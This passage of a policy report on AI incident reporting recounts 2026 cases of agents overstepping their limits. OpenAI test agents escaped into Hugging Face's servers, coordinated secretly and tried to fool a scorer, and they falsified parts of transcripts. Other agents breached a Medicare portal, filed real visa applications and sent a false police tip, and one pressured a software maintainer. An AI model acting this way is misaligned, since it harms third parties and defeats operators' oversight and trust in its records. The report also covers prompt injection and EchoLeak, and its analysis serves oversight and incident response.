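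Longpre and colleagues address the length problem more practically with their own form, FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It shows many of the optional fields only when earlier answers make them relevant. A reporting body could present the taxonomy's fields in the same way, though Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their design leads to more reports.

A more serious objection is that reporters often don't know the answers or won't share them. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website may be unable to see which version of the model is running. Bieringer and colleagues say that developers must make version numbers available to reporters. They are right, but whoever designs the form can't make developers do this.

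They suggest that a company could protect its secrets by demonstrating the cause of an incident on somebody else's model. If a string of text makes a company's language model repeat its confidential training data, the company can show that the same kind of string works on a public model. Other developers can then test their own systems without seeing the company's model or data. This works only if the company has identified the cause correctly. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could confirm that a model gave a wrong answer without revealing the model, but consider it immature for this purpose.

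These ideas protect trade secrets, but they don't protect the reporter from lawsuits. One field in the incident record lists the laws, standards and policies that the incident violated. A company's lawyers probably wouldn't let anyone fill it in candidly unless the law limited how others could use the answer.

The taxonomy also leaves out offensive use, meaning attacks in which AI is the tool. The team did this on purpose, and there is a good case for it. A report on event C should cover the criminal's account and the intended victims, and the origin of the model's training data would be irrelevant.

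The treatment of agents is harder to defend. *Mind the Gap* argues that agents will make existing disclosure systems even less suitable, yet the form mostly describes a single model. If a stranger hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the event can meet the definition, since someone has compromised the agent's integrity. The reporter could enter the hidden text under "attack", but would have to use "comments" for the tools the agent could use, the permissions it held and the steps it took afterwards, because no field covers them.

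### The ETSI standard

Bieringer and colleagues write that their taxonomy has become the basis of a standard at ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI has planned the standard, TS 104 158, in three parts and published the first two in March 2026. It modelled the first on Global CVE, a decentralised system for numbering software flaws, and the second on the OECD's reporting form. Neither part lists the taxonomy in its references.

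The first part, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), specifies a shared directory of incident databases and related resources. Each entry gives a resource's name, location and contact details. Anyone can host a copy, and no central body has to approve the entries. While drafting the framework, ETSI found a basic difference between the information people need for AI safety and the information they need for AI security.

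The second part, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), is a reporting form with the OECD's 29 fields plus one for the form's version. The version field is mandatory, as are the seven fields that the OECD makes mandatory. A reporter can mark an event as a hazard, so event C would fit. The list of severity levels seems to contain a drafting error, since it repeats "incident" and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level.

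A report on event A under the second part could record a serious incident, physical harm and a link to the training data, but it would have no dedicated field for the method of attack or the defences that failed. These presumably belong in the third part, which ETSI calls the "Security Container" and where the taxonomy would naturally fit. In June 2026, a short list of documents on the web page of *TC SAI*, the ETSI committee responsible, included the first two parts but not the third. The taxonomy's role in the standard was thus still a plan, and Bieringer and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper as though its acceptance were uncertain.

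An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is also in preparation. According to slides from NIST, the US standards agency, the draft has 36 data elements and is compatible with the OECD's framework. The OECD's form is therefore likely to shape what most reporters have to fill in, whatever happens to the security part.

### Why the CVE system is a poor fit

Software engineers have shared information about security flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system since 1999. Usually a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker gets an agreed period to fix it before anyone publishes the details. MITRE, which manages CVE, authorises other organisations to assign CVE numbers to flaws. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, assigns them for its own projects, and a researcher who disagrees with its decision can appeal to MITRE. Companion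 systems identify the affected product, classify the weakness and score its severity, so a company can quickly find out whether a flaw affects it.

A CVE entry requires a weakness that someone could exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, even if no attack or harm has occurred. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why machine learning fits this system badly. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is almost useless, and even thousands may only call for routine retraining. A report becomes useful when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Many failures fall between these extremes, and someone has to judge whether the model is broken or just imperfect.

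Most consumer models run on their developers' servers, so users can't see which version they are using, and outsiders can't reproduce a problem after the developer has changed the model. The change may involve retraining, which is slower and less predictable than correcting a line of code.

Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for machine learning when they wrote. One was for an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to build a copy. The other was for a language model that let an attacker run code. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, the CERT vulnerability centre issued a public note, but the flaw never received a CVE number. The last two cases look similar to a customer, since both left a system open to attack.

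Bieringer and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the main weaknesses of AI models are already public and affect almost every model, so another list of them would teach defenders little. Defenders lack evidence about which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and that evidence comes from incidents. The usual waiting period before disclosure also loses its purpose when no reliable fix exists. They propose that organisations instead collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which developers could use to strengthen their next models.

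*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

### MITRE's private exchange

MITRE started a separate scheme for AI incidents, called AI Incident Sharing, in September 2024. In its announcement, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the research centre involved, likens the scheme to CVE and to a system for sharing aviation safety data. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership in a trusted group, whose members receive anonymised data about other incidents. According to SecurityWeek, the scheme uses STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats.

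This arrangement gives companies a reason to report, because a submission may give them access to what others have learned. It also lowers the risk of reporting, since competitors and customers should not learn who was attacked. However, Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE's form does not allow anonymous reports, so a company still has to trust MITRE with its name. The form is also the longest of the 12 they examined, with 15 required fields.

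Bieringer and colleagues want incident reports to help all developers test their systems, but reports shared only within a closed group can't help developers outside it. For example, a small hospital supplier outside the group would learn nothing from a report about another supplier's poisoned data. Sundar (2025) wrote that 16 member organisations had supported the 2024 programme that launched the scheme, and also announced a follow-up to find new AI security incidents.

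### Flaws instead of vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues would widen the subject beyond security by defining a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. This definition requires neither an attacker nor harm, and it can cover bias, which CVE generally leaves out. The three approaches give quite different results for the test events.

| Event | AI security incident | CVE entry | Flaw |
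|---|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned model harms a patient | Yes | Unlikely, since the fault is in the data | Yes, if the errors exceed the expected rate |
| B: stolen weights | Yes, as a breach of property rights | Only for a software flaw the thief used | No, since the model did nothing unexpected |
| C: phishing of grid staff | No | No | Yes, if the model's stated limits rule out such messages |
| D: agent enters another firm's servers | Probably not | Only for a software flaw the agent used | Yes |
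| E: hiring model rejects women | Yes on a literal reading | No | Yes, if the stated intent includes fair treatment |

A company that has promised little in writing about its hiring model could deny that event E reveals a flaw. To address this problem, Cattell and colleagues propose that a model's scope should grow to include common uses the developer had not planned for. An independent panel would settle disputes, which would be difficult because a critic can pick unrepresentative examples to make a fair model look biased, and a developer can dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that nobody else can check.

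FLARE-AI applies a similarly broad idea of flaws to its reporting form. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the software uses their answers to choose the remaining questions. Another opening question diverts child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The reporter can then send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies. A rejected applicant in event E could therefore report the hiring model without first working out whether its bias is a security or safety issue.

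## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

Event D, in which an agent enters another firm's servers during a test, closely resembles a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face had no part in the test. Each company had only part of the facts, and it took them and two outside research groups about six weeks to publish a fairly full account.

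### From the break-in to OpenAI's statement

The agents did most of the damage between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected them through its own monitoring and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system had run "end to end", and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had also told law enforcement agencies. It could reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it couldn't tell whose agents they were. It supposed that an attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one.

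Anyone filling in an incident form that day would have recorded misuse by an unknown criminal. The correct label was "control incident", but only OpenAI had the information to show that.

OpenAI had not yet put that information together. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI began shutting down the tests and told the public on 21 July.

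In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This description is generous, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face's post and concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

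Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and tightened its controls. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the break-in began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message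 board.

OpenAI did make one timely report, on 6 July, when it told JFrog, the maker of the software service, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Because disclosing vulnerabilities is a long-established custom, the company that could fix the flaw learned of it within about a day. No similar custom existed for reporting the more alarming news that agents in a test had seized a server and were cooperating without permission. Other developers who ran similar tests could have learned from this near miss.

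### How the account grew

OpenAI's first statement named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, but did not give the number of agents. Because one model can run thousands of agents at once, readers had little idea of the scale.

Corrections followed, and on 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends publishing dated corrections because they preserve what an organisation knew and when, and argues that the real failure would be to change the claims silently. The same reasoning applies to official reports, since a regulator that accepted only one final report would have had to choose between a wrong one in July and a better one in late August.

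On 26 August, OpenAI published one report, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, published another with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* contrasted this with the earlier picture of "one or two agents".

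| Date | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system of unknown origin had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had done it, during a test |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical reconstruction, with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on a message board, and the activity went back to May |
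| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen signs of trouble from late May onwards |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack |

The explanation for the break-in changed, as did the numbers. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting their answers. A developer who acted on the July version might have moved its answer keys somewhere safer without addressing the agents' main aim.

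### An outside review on the company's terms

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research did the review. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after each of their first two draft reports, the second time to give them a more complete set of records. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

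OpenAI set the period the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms. The reviewers state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

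One critic blamed OpenAI rather than the reviewers for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and argued that if companies won't grant this voluntarily, the law should require it for severe enough incidents.

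METR's own account gives the critic some support. In a footnote, the reviewers admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and write that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The report is not a whitewash, since it made the incident look much larger than OpenAI's earlier statements had. The restrictions on scope weakened the report more than the redactions did. A regulator would probably most want to establish who at OpenAI knew what, and when, but the public has only the company's word on that.

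Even with full freedom to investigate, the reviewers would have struggled with the volume of evidence. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, each extremely long. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts checked, which undermines the usual assumption that the subject of an investigation hasn't altered the logs.

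METR had proposed a more thorough process at the end of July. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, it wants AI companies to routinely log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. An investigation would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause, in particular whether some part of the model's training had rewarded the behaviour.

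METR says this requires investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigation would include retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour went away. This work could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner. It already had a backlog of possible cases from May, when it documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

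The Hugging Face review covered much of the first half of that programme and little of the second. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the root cause. It describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training then reinforced the habit. The test made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The explanation is plausible, but the reviewers' remit did not include confirming OpenAI's claims.

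An investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back. The independent investigation board that Dixon and Frase proposed in 2024 would have solved that problem, but it would still need people who can make sense of 1,300 very long transcripts.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. In the other incidents of 2026, the affected organisations mostly learned of them from the AI companies.

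Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

The June breach of a Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent went unnoticed for weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found it in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led the company to review old training and test runs. Emails and texts later tabled in parliament by a minister, and cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August.

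On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Some of the delay therefore arose inside the government, and a designated contact for urgent reports might have prevented it.

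Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

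### Anthropic's disclosures and the British test

On 9 October Anthropic published a set of milder cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that the department had processed none of them when the mistake came to light. If someone had caught the May application at the time, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the model filed the other 19.

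In another case, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police dated the tip to 18 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police criticised the company for the delay.

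Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on a web tool. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the cases hard for outsiders to check or match with entries in a public database.

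Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the intrusions it disclosed on 30 July. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. The models had reached the internet from Irregular, an outside company that runs tests for Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July. Its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The institute was running the model itself, although it is the kind of public body that might otherwise receive incident reports. A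 reporting duty that applies only to developers could miss tests run by such a body or by a contractor such as Irregular.

| Event | Who noticed, and when | Whom they told, and when | Did a law on AI require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Only if it met a threshold in California's law or the EU's |
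| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | Australia had no dedicated AI safety law |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic, by early October | The White House and the State Department, by 9 October | No US federal law on AI did |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic, late September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | No US federal law on AI did |
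| UK institute's test, July | Unclear | The institute published its findings in October | Britain had no dedicated AI law |

No AI company appears to have contacted an affected organisation because a law on AI required it to. General laws on computer crime or data protection may have applied to some of the events, but they hardly address an agent that files a visa application.

### Three intervals

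Hoefer writes that the Philadelphia case points to at least three clocks. The time from an event to its publication divides into three intervals: from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying the affected organisation or an authority, and from notification to publication. The records allow rough estimates for three of the cases.

| Event | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
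|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, on OpenAI's side | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 2 weeks |
| False police tip | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 days |

In each case, the longest delay came before the company discovered the incident. Most proposals for faster reporting focus on the delay after discovery, because legal deadlines usually start then.

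If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, a law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have set a deadline of 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its report. Meeting that deadline would have cut the Australian government's wait from 83 days to 69. The same law would probably have changed nothing in Philadelphia, since Anthropic seems to have notified the police within about 15 days of finding the tip. The police would still have waited 81 days, even with Anthropic in full compliance.

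A 24-hour deadline would do more to shorten the second interval, but it would not shorten the first and might even lengthen it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search what it described as billions of old runs. Under a rule that starts the clock at discovery, that search would have created the duty to report, while a company that never searched would have broken no deadline. To shorten the first interval, a law would have to require monitoring or start the clock when a competent company should have noticed the incident.

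The date of discovery is also debatable. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could name 20 July, when its staff connected the agents to the break-in, or 19 July, when the alert came. A strict regulator might choose 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, or late May, when a team first saw the message board. Both of those dates fall before the break-in, so using them depends on whether the law counts the earlier events as incidents in their own right. If it did, OpenAI would have had something to report before Hugging Face was harmed.

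A duty to notify an authority doesn't determine how long the third interval lasts either. Hugging Face published within days, while it was still assessing the damage. The Australian government knew about the Medicare breach for about two weeks before the public did, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce it first. Those messages became public only on 23 November, more than five months after the agent entered the portal.

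## The US federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026 the US government published a definition of a control incident that would cover the events of 5 July at OpenAI, when agents took over an internal software service, even if no break-in at Hugging Face had followed. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies for standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. The agencies write "super intelligence" where others write "AI". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes "super intelligence" as the government's new preferred term.

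The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that this applies especially to models that are unreleased or run with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents behind the 2026 incidents were of this kind.

### The definition, clause by clause

A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge of it.

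The definition covers only agents. The hospital model in event A only labels scans, and the hiring model in event E only evaluates applications. Neither is likely to count as an agent, so the harm they cause would probably not be a control incident, however severe.

The federal definition does not define "significant". An agent can exceed its limits by opening a single unauthorised folder or by seizing a server, and each organisation has to decide where between the two an incident begins.

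"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If a company orders its agent to break into a competitor's network, the company has probably committed a crime, but it has not lost control of the agent.

The limits can be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", such as a firewall or a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent must have compromised the limit, so doing a task badly isn't enough. For example, a coding agent that writes bad code in its assigned folder hasn't caused a control incident.

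The definition covers actions that "may or may not affect an external party", so a control incident need not harm anyone outside the organisation. A control incident that harms no one would be at most a hazard in the OECD's terms. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. An agent's attempt to reach the internet would probably qualify if a firewall blocked it. The agencies therefore include events two steps short of harm, which seems right for a technology whose failures are still poorly understood.

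In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described the same concept more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A company that trained its staff from the press release would record different incidents from one that used the guidance. Hidden text on a web page can make an agent act against its user's intent, which fits the press release but not the guidance. The takeover of an internal test server fits the guidance, but whether it has "real-world impacts" is debatable.

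### Source and target

The agencies compare their definition of a control incident with federal law's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that, without lawful authority, endanger the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of information or an information system. The information or system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

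A single event can be both, as these invented examples show.

| Example | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom | No | Yes |
| An agent hired to test one firm's website breaks into another firm's, uninstructed | Yes | Yes, for the second firm |
| An agent told to compare air fares buys a ticket on the company's card | Yes, if the purchase is significant | Not in the usual sense, since no data or system is in danger |
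| A warehouse agent drives a robot arm into an area its operator had closed to it | Yes | Not in the usual sense |

The ticket shows why companies wanted a new definition. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of comments sent to NIST, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both thought the existing federal definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The agent was authorised to use the card, so it is hard to say that anyone acted "without lawful authority".

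Their complaint is a little overstated, because the law also counts violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies as cybersecurity incidents, and a lawyer could argue that the purchase was such a violation. But that clause treats the purchase as a breach of office rules. The new definition is more useful to an investigator who wants to know why the agent bought the ticket, because it focuses on the task the operator set and what the agent did beyond it.

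### Why a tricked agent counts as instructed

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, like the emails that fooled the assistant in the first section. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone secretly trains into a model so that a particular word or signal will trigger it. A footnote in the guidance classes the actions resulting from either as instructed, even though the operator did not want them.

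This follows from the division between source and target. In an injection, an outsider attacks the agent and directs it, so the agent is a target and the operator has an attacker to look for. Hoefer makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which can produce the same headlines as an agent that crosses a boundary on its own.

The exclusion covers only adversarial sources. Suppose an agent switches off security logging before installing a program because the program's manual, written in good faith, recommends it. The instruction came from neither the operator nor an adversary, so the action is "uninstructed" under the definition. That is probably the right result, since the operator's controls failed and there is no attacker to find, but the word is misleading because the agent did follow an instruction.

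A bigger difficulty is that the classification depends on a cause the operator may not know. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, the operator at first sees only the outgoing message. Finding out whether hidden text prompted the agent to send it may take days. In July, Hugging Face wrongly thought an attacker was behind the agents in its servers, and an operator could just as easily miss a real attacker.

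### Vague orders, implied limits and mixed causes

Suppose an operator tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the only backups. The definition concerns direction to take the action in question, and nobody told the agent to delete backups. On this reading the deletion was uninstructed, though the company might argue that there was no control incident because it had directed the agent to delete files. The deletion almost certainly broke an implied limit as well.

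*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a similar case, in which an agent with access to a user's machine made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. The paper includes unclear instructions among the causes an investigator should look for. The federal agencies ask operators to state the scope of each task and any restrictions on it, which would prevent many disputes over whether an agent followed its instructions. But a company that wants to record few incidents has a reason to keep its instructions vague, because that makes it easier to say the agent followed them.

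Implied limits cause a related problem, since no operator can list everything an agent must not do and a definition restricted to written rules could miss violations of unwritten ones. For example, Anthropic's model filed real visa applications after a practice form failed to load, although everyone understood the task to be an exercise. Hoefer reasonably thinks this case looks much like a control incident.

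The drawback is that the operator decides afterwards what it had implied. One workable criterion is whether the operator would have refused if the agent had asked first. Anthropic would plainly have refused to let an agent submit visa applications during a test. The criterion is less helpful when a coding agent fixes the bug it was given and also rewrites a neighboring module, because some managers would have agreed to that and others wouldn't.

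Incidents with mixed causes are the hardest to classify. Suppose an attacker hides text on a web page that tells an agent to send a contract to a stranger. The agent has no access to the contract, so it guesses an administrator's password to fetch it, although the hidden text never mentioned a password. According to the footnote, injected actions should not be treated as the "primary cause" of a control incident. This wording could allow the password guess to count as a control incident and the rest as a cybersecurity incident, but the agencies don't explain how to pick a primary cause when an event has several.

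Ezell and colleagues avoid having to pick one. They sort causes into three groups and expect an incident to have causes from more than one of them:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Here, a filter failed to catch the hidden text.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its setting. The web page was malicious, and the password was weak enough to guess.
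- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The agent treated text on a web page as an order. The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

This approach is better for preventing a repeat because each cause suggests a different fix, but it doesn't settle whether the event should be included in a count of control incidents. An operator is probably safest filing two linked records, one for the attack and one for what the agent added to it.

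### Events B, C and D

Event B, the theft of model weights, is not a control incident, because a person, not an agent, took the copy. It is a cybersecurity incident, with no need to show harm. The federal law would cover it even if the developer couldn't tell whether the intruder had copied anything. If an agent had sent the weights to an outside server without being told to, the same loss would also be a control incident.

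In event C, a criminal instructs a model to write phishing messages to grid staff. The model complies, so this is neither a control incident nor a near miss. The grid company may still have a cybersecurity incident, since the messages put its systems in imminent danger. Nelson (2026) calls AI's role in such a case "deceiver" in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides on NIST's guide to incident response.

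Event D is the kind of event the definition is meant to cover. An agent under test entered another firm's servers without being told to, and it does not matter that nobody was injured. The event is also a cybersecurity incident for the other firm. It would still be a control incident if a badly configured test had left the agent a way out, because the agencies list the exploitation of such human errors among their examples of control incidents. It would not be one if an engineer had typed the wrong firm's address into the agent's instructions, because the agent would then have gone where its operator sent it.

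### Evidence, severity and reports

The agencies want organisations to collect, keep and analyse the evidence after an incident. According to Hoefer, this involves reconstructing what the agents did, keeping logs that resist tampering, analysing the root cause and writing a report on the response. Tamper resistance matters because METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified parts of some transcripts.

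Johnson reports that the guidance also warns companies not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor their agents. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this work because their researchers had too much data to review themselves. The agencies also recommend using independent auditors and briefing senior executives on the risks before they decide to pause or restart a project, but neither step adds time for reading transcripts.

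There is no common severity scale yet. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scores for control incidents and near misses, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until they finish that work, a "level 3" at one company may be a "level 1" at another. With a shared scale, companies would at least be trying to measure the same thing, but their scores would still sometimes differ, since MIT's two reviewers often disagreed while using the same scale.

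Under the last three practices, which concern reporting, an organisation should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. Hoefer describes channels to all three agencies for both incidents and near misses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, separates formal notice to a designated authority from continuing knowledge sharing among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This separation would ease the conflict between reporting quickly and explaining an incident fully.

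All of the guidance is voluntary, including reporting, although the White House had demanded immediate disclosure a week earlier.

If companies did comply, officials could receive many reports and, without a severity scale, would have no agreed way to decide which to read first. Johnson writes that, according to many researchers at the frontier companies, hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. Near misses would add to that number.

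### The records needed to explain an agent's action

An operator needs to know what the agent had read to tell whether an action was uninstructed, and that evidence may disappear before anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should contain from the start from what a company should keep in case an investigator wants it.

| Type of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
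|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or harmless extracts | Everything that went into and came out of the model and each other component, with times |
| The AI system | Exact version, links to public documents, settings that aren't sensitive | Training methods, test results and a record of changes between versions |
| Tools, such as a browser or a bank account | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with it, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

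The table covers much of what the security taxonomy of Bieringer and colleagues leaves out about agents.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, to show why the extra records would be useful. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. The first fault probably calls for a clearer separation between trusted and untrusted text, and the second for different training. An investigator could try to determine which fault occurred by reading the model's written reasoning, though such reasoning does not always match what produced the action.

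Under the federal definition, an attack through EchoLeak would not be a control incident, because an adversary directs the agent. But investigators would need the same logs as for a control incident to establish that an adversary was involved. Operators should therefore preserve the evidence of any suspicious action before classifying the event.

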